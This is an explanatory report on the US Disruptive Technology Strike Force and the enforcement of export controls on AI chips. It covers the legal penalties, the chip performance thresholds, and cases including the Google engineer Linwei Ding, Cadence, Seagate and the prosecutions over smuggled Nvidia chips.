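# The US Disruptive Technology Strike Force and the enforcement of AI chip export controls

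## What the Strike Force is and what it enforces

The Disruptive Technology Strike Force is a joint unit of the US Justice and Commerce Departments, launched on 16 February 2023 to stop China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from illegally acquiring sensitive American technology. Justice's National Security Division, which oversees prosecutions for espionage and export crimes, leads it jointly with Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules, issues licenses and investigates violations. Its cases have concerned missile parts, aircraft brakes, stolen source code and many ordinary electronic components. It also covers AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best known come from the American company Nvidia.

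The Strike Force's members enforce export controls, which forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how to certain places, users or uses without a government license. The Strike Force has no statute or penalties of its own.

### The law and its penalties

For most of the past half century, these controls lacked a secure legal basis. Congress passed export statutes in 1969 and 1979 but repeatedly let them lapse, so presidents relied on a 1977 law on economic emergencies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) replaced this arrangement with a permanent one. *In the ‘Strike Zone’* (New York Law Journal, September 2025), by three practicing lawyers, recounts this history. BIS administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, which require an exporter to determine what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what the recipient will do with it.

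Whether an export needs a license depends on the combination of answers. A chip that needs no license for Germany may need one for China. A part too ordinary to need a license for most Chinese buyers may need one if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that exporters need a license to supply. BIS often refuses these licenses. Much of the difficulty comes from "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. A smuggler can also lie in answer to any of the four questions, for example by describing a controlled chip as a generic computer part or inventing a customer. In diversion, the goods go to a buyer or country other than the one declared. In transshipment, they travel through a third country, which can hide their final destination.

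One illegal shipment can lead to a criminal case, an administrative case, or both. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant broke the rules willfully. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, from *Bryan v. United States* (1998), that means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it violated. Private messages and false paperwork are important to prosecutors because they can help prove this knowledge. The maximum penalty under ECRA is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (December 2025) gives these figures for an executive accused in a chip case. Prosecutors often add or substitute other charges. Smuggling and theft of trade secrets each carry up to ten years, and the general federal conspiracy offense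 up to five.

BIS brings administrative cases itself, and for most violations it need not prove intent. A company that ships a controlled item without a license is liable even if its staff misread the rules. These cases cannot lead to prison, but ECRA allows a fine of $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company or person from trading in goods covered by the regulations and forbids others to supply them. If BIS expects an imminent violation, it can impose a temporary order without first hearing the other side. Temporary orders normally last up to 180 days and can be renewed. Such an order may well hurt an airline that depends on American spare parts more than a fine would.

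David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, said that "ECRA's financial penalties are not enough to punish and deter bad actors," according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. He added that his office had a budget of $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties. Much of that total probably came from Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, whose criminal penalties the Justice Department's *FY 2027 Performance Budget* puts at nearly $118 million.

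### Which chips need a license

BIS first placed specific controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, with a rule that required a license to send China any chip that met both of two thresholds. The first was a computing speed of 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second in exchanging data with other chips. The second test made some sense, since training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's A100, then its standard data-center chip, scored 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second. The newer H100 exceeded both thresholds.

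A chip that failed either test could still be exported, however, so Nvidia designed one. It cut the A100's data-exchange speed to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the computing speed the same, and legally sold the result in China as the A800. It later made the H800 the same way.

BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test. Under the revised rule, a computing score of 4,800 is enough by itself to require a license, so the A800, which has the same score as the A100, needed one. The revision also introduced "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip scoring as little as 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more, which makes it harder to get around the limit by buying many small, efficient chips instead of a few big ones. A lower tier covers somewhat weaker data-center chips, with one of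 its thresholds at a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,368, just below that threshold.

The revision also extended the license requirement to some forty more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever their offices were. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand stayed off the list, so a seller could still ship there freely if the buyer was what it claimed to be. A prosecutor therefore has to get the chip model, the date and the real customer right. Sending an A800 to Shanghai, for example, broke no rule on chip performance in the summer of 2023 but required a license in December.

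### How the Strike Force works

The Justice Department's founding announcement, *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, named Matthew Olsen, the Assistant Attorney General for National Security, and Matthew Axelrod, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement, as the leaders. The technologies it listed were supercomputing, AI, advanced manufacturing, quantum computing and biosciences. The law firm Steptoe observed that nobody had clearly defined "disruptive technologies". The cases support this observation, since they include aircraft brakes and fire-suppression equipment, which are not usually considered disruptive.

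Each member brings powers that the others lack. BIS knows the licensing rules and can impose fines and denial orders. The FBI contributes counterintelligence work, and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) contributes experience with smuggling and customs. US Attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district, prosecute the cases with the National Security Division's export-control section. Fourteen of their offices joined at the start, from 12 metropolitan regions: Atlanta, Boston, Chicago, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, New York, Phoenix, Portland, San Jose and Washington. Two of the offices were in the New York region and two in the Washington region.

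Three months after the launch, Olsen described 14 local cells and a shared team of data analysts in *Assistant Attorney General for National Security Matthew G. Olsen Delivers Remarks*. The analysts look for gaps in enforcement and help decide what to pursue first. By February 2024 there were 15 cells, according to the Justice Department's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit*. At that summit in Phoenix, the leaders added a fifth agency, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which investigates crimes affecting the US military. They also announced teams in three more districts, Eastern North Carolina, Western Texas and Southern Georgia.

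The strike force's work with foreign governments is harder to assess. After the 2023 Camp David summit between the US, Japanese and South Korean leaders, the two departments "took steps to establish" a Disruptive Technology Protection Network with Japan and South Korea to share information and enforcement methods, according to the Justice Department's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024). That document credits no case to the network. Cooperation with Ukraine was more tangible. In the fall of 2023, Olsen and Axelrod toured a forensic institute in Kyiv that stores Russian drones and electronic components from the battlefield. Markings on such parts can lead investigators to the American distributor that sold them. Ukrainian officials then came to Phoenix to brief the local teams.

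### The record

The first five cases came in May 2023. The Justice Department announced them together, with four arrests.

| Defendants | District | Technology and alleged destination | Latest stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaos Bogonikolos | Eastern New York | Military and dual-use electronics, Russia | Guilty plea; 15 months |
| Oleg Patsulya, Vasilii Besedin | Arizona | Aircraft parts, including brakes, Russia | Guilty pleas; 70 months and two years |
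| Liming Li | Central California | Source code for precision-measurement software, China | Criminal complaint, May 2023 |
| Weibao Wang | Northern California | Apple source code for self-driving cars, China | Indictment, May 2023; defendant in China |
| Xiangjiang Qiao | Southern New York | Graphite for missile parts, Iran | Indictment, May 2023; defendant in China |

These investigations began before the Strike Force existed. Federal agents searched Wang's home in June 2018, and he flew to Guangzhou that same night. The FBI searched Li's home in 2020. When an official document credits a case to the Strike Force, the member agencies coordinated the case under that name at some point, but the Strike Force may not have discovered it. Every total that follows may include such cases.

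By its first anniversary the Strike Force had brought charges in 14 cases, of which seven concerned Russia, four China and three Iran. (An early version of the fact sheet, which the trade newsletter WTTL reproduced, had eight for Russia, but the archived official page lists seven.) Three of the China cases were against former employees accused of taking trade secrets, and the fourth was against a Belgian accused of seeking accelerometers, motion sensors with aerospace and military uses. The Iran cases concerned Qiao's graphite, parts for drones and ballistic missiles, and an Iranian father and son accused of buying American goods for their government. BIS had also issued temporary denial orders against 29 entities, including airlines and freight forwarders.

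None of the 14 cases was about AI chips, and none concerned North Korea. The closest to AI was Wang's, which involved self-driving cars. Yet Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco had called AI a top enforcement priority for the Strike Force. Timing is probably part of the reason, since the chip rule was only four months old when the Strike Force launched and such cases are slow. In one that prosecutors brought in March 2026, the alleged conspiracy began in May 2023.

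The strike force's total reached 24 cases and 34 defendants in September 2024. The Justice Department's announcement, reprinted by Texas Border Business as *Three Cases Tied to Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, covered three new prosecutions. They involved drone electronics for Russia, laser welding machines for a Russian nuclear plant, and emails impersonating American researchers to obtain aerospace software. A day later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Justice Department Announces Five Cases Tied to Disruptive Technology Strike Force* (2024) raised the number of new cases to five. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Strike Force Cases Highlight Focus on National Security Priorities* (2024) describes the other two, which concerned aircraft parts for Iran. The three-case announcement and the law firm's article both give a total of 24, so it is unclear whether the first count already included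 the two Iran cases. No later official total has surfaced.

### A Russian procurement network

Bogonikolos's case shows how a buyer under sanctions can get American electronics. The orders came from two Moscow companies, Serniya Engineering and Sertal, which worked under the direction of Russian intelligence, according to the criminal complaint. Neither could order directly from an American supplier, so they needed an intermediary. Bogonikolos ran the Aratos Group, a set of defense and technology companies in Greece and the Netherlands. He would have seemed a plausible customer to a supplier who looked him up, because both countries belong to NATO and one Aratos company had been a finalist in a NATO innovation contest.

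The complaint said he was recruited in 2017. He then bought advanced electronics and testing equipment, certified in writing that Aratos was the end user and would not send the goods elsewhere, and shipped them to Russia. "I sign that the items are only for Netherlands," he wrote about one order, adding a winking face. The alleged recipients included nuclear and quantum research facilities and a unit of Russia's foreign intelligence service. He could answer the first of the four questions in the regulations truthfully and lie about the other three.

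Vadim Yermolenko, a US and Russian citizen living in New Jersey, handled money for the network. He helped set up shell companies and American bank accounts, and more than $12 million passed through accounts he owned or controlled. One of those accounts paid for sniper ammunition that never got past Estonia. Yermolenko pleaded guilty in November 2024 to three conspiracy charges, including one under ECRA, and a judge later sentenced him to 30 months, according to the Justice Department's *New Jersey Resident Sentenced*. Bogonikolos pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy and conspiracy to violate ECRA, and received the 15-month sentence shown above.

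A second network ran through two companies in Brooklyn. RFE/RL's *Tajik-Russian, Russian-Canadian Plead Guilty To Exporting U.S. Electronics To Russia* reports that prosecutors linked it to more than 300 shipments of restricted goods. One organizer, Nikolay Goltsev, pleaded guilty to an export conspiracy and received 40 months. His wife, Kristina Puzyreva, received 24 months for conspiring to launder the proceeds. The Justice Department credits the Strike Force in this case. Sentences in these Russia cases range from 15 to 70 months, far below the 20-year maximum that announcements of charges tend to feature.

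### Status under the second Trump administration

The Strike Force worked on all seven of its first-year Russia cases with Task Force KleptoCapture, a Justice Department unit that enforced sanctions and export controls against Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Attorney General Pamela Bondi disbanded that unit in February 2025, but the New York Law Journal reported in September 2025 that the Strike Force was still operating. It noted that officials had credited the Strike Force that April for charges over American drone parts for Iran. The same article quotes an observer at BIS's 2025 conference who described enforcement against China as "hot, Russia not so much."

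After that, official references to the Strike Force are sparse. In a release of 28 February 2025 about a North Carolina man's guilty plea over an attempted export to China, the Justice Department (2025) still described the Strike Force in full and named the two offices that lead it. John Eisenberg now holds the Justice post and Peters the Commerce post, so they presumably lead it. The April 2025 credit is the latest known, and no official document from 2026 is known to name the Strike Force. The National Security Division's budget request for fiscal 2027, published in 2026, discusses the diversion of AI chips and names another joint task force, on the Hamas attack of October 2023, but does not mention the Strike Force.

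The agencies have continued to work together. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (March 2026), on an alleged plan to send AI chips to China through Thailand, lists BIS, the FBI, HSI and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service as investigators and a National Security Division lawyer among the prosecutors. These are the five Strike Force agencies, and the case is in one of the unit's original districts, but the press release does not mention the Strike Force. The public documents do not show whether the unit still exists and press officers have stopped using its name, or whether it has lapsed without an announcement.

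The loss of staff is better documented. The division's export-control section had 45 criminal prosecutors in mid-2024 and 27 by the time of the budget request, while its open matters stayed at about 1,500. The request also reports 67 charged cases for fiscal 2025, compared with 139 the year before. But the newer figure covers only cases the section ran with a US Attorney's office, so the apparent drop may partly reflect a change in counting.

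## The cases against a Google engineer and against companies

The best-known AI case credited to the Strike Force was against Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He copied documents on how the company builds and runs its AI supercomputers. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, but the judge later threw out the espionage convictions. The case involved no chip shipments or export-control charges.

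### What Ding copied

Ding wrote software that helped GPUs run efficiently in Google's data centers, so he had authorized access to much of what he took. Google buys its GPUs, but it also designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and connects thousands of them into a single system. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the stolen secrets into seven categories. Three concern TPUs: the internal specifications of the chip's main components, the design of the chips and the machines that hold them, and the software that manages them. Two cover Google's GPU machines and their software. The last two concern a custom network card, the SmartNIC, which moves data quickly between machines.

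A rival with these documents would still need to make or buy the chips, but it could save years of engineering work in getting thousands of them to run as one computer. Prosecutors told the jury that the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process," according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

From May 2022, the engineer copied text from Google's internal files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but the conversion helped him avoid immediate detection. Over about a year he moved 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's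 announcement of the verdict gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages, which may cover only the 105 documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets.

### Two Chinese companies

Less than a month after the uploads began, the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer. The young company was working on software to speed up AI on GPUs. The offer was 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu without telling Google.

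By May 2023 Ding had founded a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. It proposed to build a cluster management system, the software that divides work among thousands of chips. Ding's work at Google was close to this. MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup incubator, accepted Zhisuan, and an affiliate of the incubator took 7% of the company in return for capital. Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing that November. A few days later he circulated a company document that mentioned his team's experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

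According to the indictment, Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded them as a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Within weeks he downloaded the stolen files to his personal computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned of his investor pitch, searched his network history and found the uploads. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on three days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

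### The charges and the verdict

Attorney General Merrick Garland announced the arrest at a lawyers' conference in San Francisco in March 2024. The original indictment contained four counts of trade secret theft. A new indictment in February 2025 raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, one for each category of secrets. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested* and its release on the new indictment both credit the Strike Force with coordinating the case. The department's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, does not mention the Strike Force and names only the FBI as investigator, whereas the arrest release also named the Commerce Department.

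At trial the defense disputed whether the documents were trade secrets. The law protects a secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it, and Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files. The indictment had described access as limited to employees whose jobs required it. Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo also told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's pitches to investors, in which he said he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's supercomputer. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts.

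### Why the espionage convictions fell

To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant the secret to benefit someone other than its owner and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner. To prove economic espionage, they must show that he intended or knew that the offense would benefit a foreign government, its agent, or its "instrumentality", such as a government-controlled company. An ordinary private company in China does not qualify. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for each theft count.

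Ding first argued that espionage requires a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that argument in June 2025 because the statute contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. A thief working alone can commit economic espionage if he intends to help a foreign government, even one that doesn't know about him. But in the same ruling, Chhabria called the claim that Ding wanted to benefit China rather than himself "dubious", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

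Prosecutors had evidence of links between Ding and the Chinese state. His investor presentation cited national policies on AI. In December 2023 he prepared an application to a government talent program in Shanghai that rewards people for bringing expertise to China, and wrote that his product would help China match international levels of computing power. An internal memo that month listed government agencies and universities as customers. Prosecutors also told the jury that he planned to help two state-controlled entities develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

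Every count in the indictment covered a period that ended on 17 April 2023, but this evidence came from the following autumn and winter. Intent has to exist when the defendant commits the crime. According to Courthouse News, Chhabria said at a hearing in mid-2026 that Ding's conduct in September or October was poor evidence of what he had intended in April.

Prosecutors argued that a jury could infer that Ding had planned to work with state entities from the start, in May 2022. They also argued that his download of the files to his own computer in December 2023 continued the same crime, which would have made the theft coincide with the evidence of intent. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April, and that the government had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft. Fondo said that prosecutors "could have cured it with a few sentences."

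On 20 August 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts but upheld his convictions on the seven theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The defense lawyers Adams and Brown concluded in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent to help a government.

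Under this ruling, a talent-program application could still prove espionage in another case. An application made before the copying began would have been much stronger evidence. Prosecutors may well have lost these counts because of how they framed the charges and argued them at trial.

### The sentence, the appeal and the sanctions

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The sentence may have been kept under a year because immigration law treats a theft offense with a sentence of at least one year as an "aggravated felony", which has severe consequences for a noncitizen. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports disagree about the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing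 secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000. The lower figure is somewhat more likely because Miller writes for a specialist legal news service and attributes the amount to the judge, but only the written judgment would settle it.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government can also appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a guilty verdict, because a win would only restore the verdict, but it is not known to have done so.

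On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, two of them investment funds, accusing them of taking part in or supporting the theft. It did not sanction Rongshu. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or debt. The sanctions do not freeze assets. The department used a 2023 law against foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, so it did not have to show that China's government benefited.

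### Two other thefts and the China Initiative

Chenguang Gong received a far longer sentence than Ding for a theft that also involved thousands of files. Gong, a US and Chinese citizen, took more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles. They covered infrared sensors that detect missile launches and help fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. He pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets and received 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the Justice Department. His case was one of the 14 the Strike Force listed in its first year.

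Klaus Pflugbeil, a Canadian living in China, tried to sell technology he had taken from a former employer, a Canadian maker of battery-assembly equipment that Tesla bought in 2019. He and a partner used a business in China to offer it to customers, some of whom were undercover American agents. The Justice Department credited the Strike Force when it announced his arrest in March 2024. Pflugbeil pleaded guilty to conspiring to send trade secrets and was sentenced to 24 months. His attempts to sell the technology and the military value of Gong's files probably help explain why both men got longer sentences than Ding, even though they pleaded guilty and he went to trial.

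Cases like these invite comparison with the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Its stated purpose was to counter economic espionage, but in many of its cases prosecutors accused university researchers of hiding Chinese funding or jobs on grant forms. Several cases failed, including those against Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, whom a judge acquitted, and Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose charges prosecutors dropped. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021), in *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, examined 77 cases and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted. Olsen, then head of the National Security Division, ended the program. He said his review had found no racial bias in its decisions, but that grouping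 cases under that name had created a harmful perception of bias.

Part of this criticism does not apply to the cases brought by the Strike Force, which Olsen helped launch a year later. Half of its first-year cases concerned Russia, and its defendants have included Greek, Belgian and Russian citizens. None of its known cases is about paperwork for a research grant. Ding and Gong took valuable files from private employers, and neither man's theft conviction depended on a vague idea of loyalty to China.

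The answer is weaker for trade-secret cases considered alone. Li, Wang, Gong and Ding, the defendants in the Strike Force's early cases against former employees, were all of Chinese origin. Pflugbeil is the main exception to this pattern. Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the espionage case if another country had been involved, Law360 reported. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. A list of prosecutions cannot settle whether the government treats similar thefts alike, because it leaves out the cases that prosecutors declined. But Ding's espionage counts shared a familiar weakness of the China Initiative, in that the government could prove what the defendant did much more easily than a connection to Beijing.

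### Cadence Design Systems

Cadence faced a different kind of case, over software and equipment that it sold openly to a customer that used a false name. Cadence, based in San Jose, California, makes electronic design automation tools, which engineers use to lay out and test chips with billions of transistors. The customer was China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university that builds supercomputers. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015, saying that its supercomputers were believed to support nuclear explosive activities.

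The sales continued under the name Central South CAD Center, an alias for the university. In May 2015 Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Staff in China hid the customer's identity from the company's export-compliance officers and installed some of the hardware on the university's campus. BIS added the alias to the university's Entity List entry in 2019, but sales continued into 2020. Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary also transferred design technology without a license to Phytium, a chip company closely tied to the university.

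In July 2025, Cadence admitted this conduct and agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. No known official document credits the Strike Force with the case, and no individual employee is known to face charges.

Cadence agreed to forfeit about $45.3 million, the value of the illegal sales, and to pay a criminal fine. Federal law allows a fine of twice the gain from a crime, or $90.6 million here, but the Justice Department reduced it by 20% for partial cooperation, to about $72.5 million. The forfeiture and fine totaled just under $118 million. BIS imposed a separate administrative penalty of more than $95 million for 61 violations. The two agencies credited Cadence for overlapping payments, which reduced the combined amount it owed from $213 million to about $140 million. The company also accepted three years of probation.

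### What disclosure is worth

Cadence received no credit for self-reporting because it did not tell the National Security Division about the sales in time. Under the division's policy when Cadence settled, a company that promptly disclosed a possible crime, cooperated fully and fixed the problem could normally expect to avoid prosecution and a fine, though it had to give up its illegal profits. A company could lose that presumption if there were aggravating factors, such as exports to a military customer or concealment by senior managers.

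Cadence might therefore have faced a criminal case even if it had come forward. But the policy also promised companies in that position a fine at least 50% below the maximum. For Cadence, that would have meant a fine of at most $45.3 million, a saving of at least $27 million.

BIS uses a similar discount. For the most serious violations, its guidelines set the starting penalty at up to the legal maximum, or up to half of it if the company disclosed the violation. Since 2023 BIS has also treated deliberately not disclosing a significant violation as a reason to increase the penalty. If detection is rare, staying silent may still look cheaper to a company than disclosing, even with a large discount, so the policy depends on investigators finding a fair number of violations themselves.

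### Foreign-made goods and foreign factories

Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, was penalized for misjudging how far US export controls reach. The foreign direct product rule can apply those controls to an item made abroad if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. In August 2020 BIS extended the rule to cover many more goods destined for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company. Seagate's two main competitors stopped supplying Huawei, but Seagate decided that the rule did not cover its foreign-made drives and sent Huawei more than 7.4 million of them, worth about $1.1 billion, over the next year. BIS disagreed because the factories used equipment covered by the rule. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in installments over five years, the largest penalty BIS had imposed until then in a purely administrative case.

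The same rule applies to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, because its factories depend on American equipment. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC had supplied matching chips to Sophgo, a Chinese design company. It halted those shipments and notified the US government. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, and in April Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. No penalty is known to have followed. The case shows how a front company can get AI chips directly from the factory, without smuggling finished Nvidia products.

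Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, used its own subsidiary to send ion implanters to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which had been on the Entity List since December 2020. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. The company built them in Massachusetts and shipped them to South Korea for further assembly before they went to SMIC. BIS found 56 violations in 2021 and 2022, involving equipment worth about $126 million. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the goods. Applied Materials said that the Justice Department had closed its own investigation without action. Like the Seagate and TSMC matters, the case is not known to have been officially credited to the Strike Force.

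## The prosecutions over Nvidia chips smuggled to China

American prosecutors have brought at least six criminal cases over the alleged smuggling of Nvidia's AI chips to China. Unlike Cadence and Seagate, which sold under their own names, most of the sellers in these cases allegedly disguised their sales with shell companies, invented customers or false labels. No official document is known to credit the Strike Force with any of the six, although its member agencies investigated several of them.

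### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu ran Hao Global, a company in the suburbs of Houston with almost no assets. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department. (The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory.) Hsu and the company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025. Prosecutors announced the pleas on 8 December as part of a wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper. They called Hsu's conviction the first for smuggling AI technology, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025).

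Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them as "adapter modules" and "computer servers", according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). He also used false certificates about who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. Court filings mention more than 7,000 chips, according to Particle.news' *DOJ Secures AI-Chip Smuggling Plea*, so the $160 million total works out at about $23,000 per chip. That total includes attempted exports, so some of the chips may not have reached China.

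The December announcement also covered two men accused of conspiring independently of Hsu. Fanyue Gong, a Chinese citizen, owned a technology company in New York. Benlin Yuan, a Canadian, headed the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Both allegedly worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong dates his alleged offenses from November 2023, almost a year before Hsu's exports began.

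Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates obtained chips through straw purchasers, who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license. Claiming to have a US customer is especially useful to a smuggler because a domestic sale involves no export. Workers at several American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, SANDKYAN, and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabeled chips for the Hong Kong company and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. After federal authorities detained some equipment, he allegedly led discussions about what story might get it released.

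Federal agents seized a shipment in Atlanta in February 2025. On 12 May an undercover agent watched workers changing the labels at a warehouse in New Jersey. Federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The Justice Department put the operation's total seizures at more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, a separate figure from the $50 million wired to Hsu.

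Hsu agreed to cooperate with prosecutors. He faces up to ten years in prison. The court scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but no sentence is publicly known.

### The fight over White House records

Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. Hours after prosecutors announced the charges, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. Lawyers for one of the two men argued that records of Trump's deliberations with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence.

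In early June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to give the defense unpublished presidential material on the policy. He reasoned that the president and the Justice Department together form the branch of government that prosecutes, and he had indicated that refusing would justify dismissing the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the communications were privileged, and maintained that the exports still lacked a license when the alleged smuggling took place in 2025.

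The prosecutors' point about timing looks strong. A later change of policy would not normally excuse an earlier export without a license, and Trump's announcement concerned the H200, not the H100. Private White House discussions could hardly have affected the defendants' beliefs about the law unless the defendants knew of them. The announcement may still help the defense with a jury, which will hear that the government now allows sales of a chip it once described as too dangerous to export.

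Hoyt withdrew his demand on 15 June, the day the trial had been due to start. The withdrawal was one paragraph at the end of an order postponing the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). No new trial date is known.

### The Super Micro case

In the New York case, an indictment unsealed on 19 March 2026 charged three people over the alleged diversion of servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office, worked for the company. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

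Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They allegedly told executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Meanwhile, the defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly gave Super Micro false records so that its staff would approve the sales.

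The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department accuses the men of conspiring to divert "billions of dollars' worth", but its announcement gives a value only for servers that went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Those were worth at least $510 million, about a fifth of the buyer's purchases, though news reports often describe the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. The full amount diverted may well be much higher than $510 million, since that figure covers only a few weeks.

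When Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025, the real servers were allegedly gone, and the defendants had allegedly arranged for thousands of non-working replicas to take their place in the warehouses. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers and that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in the region.

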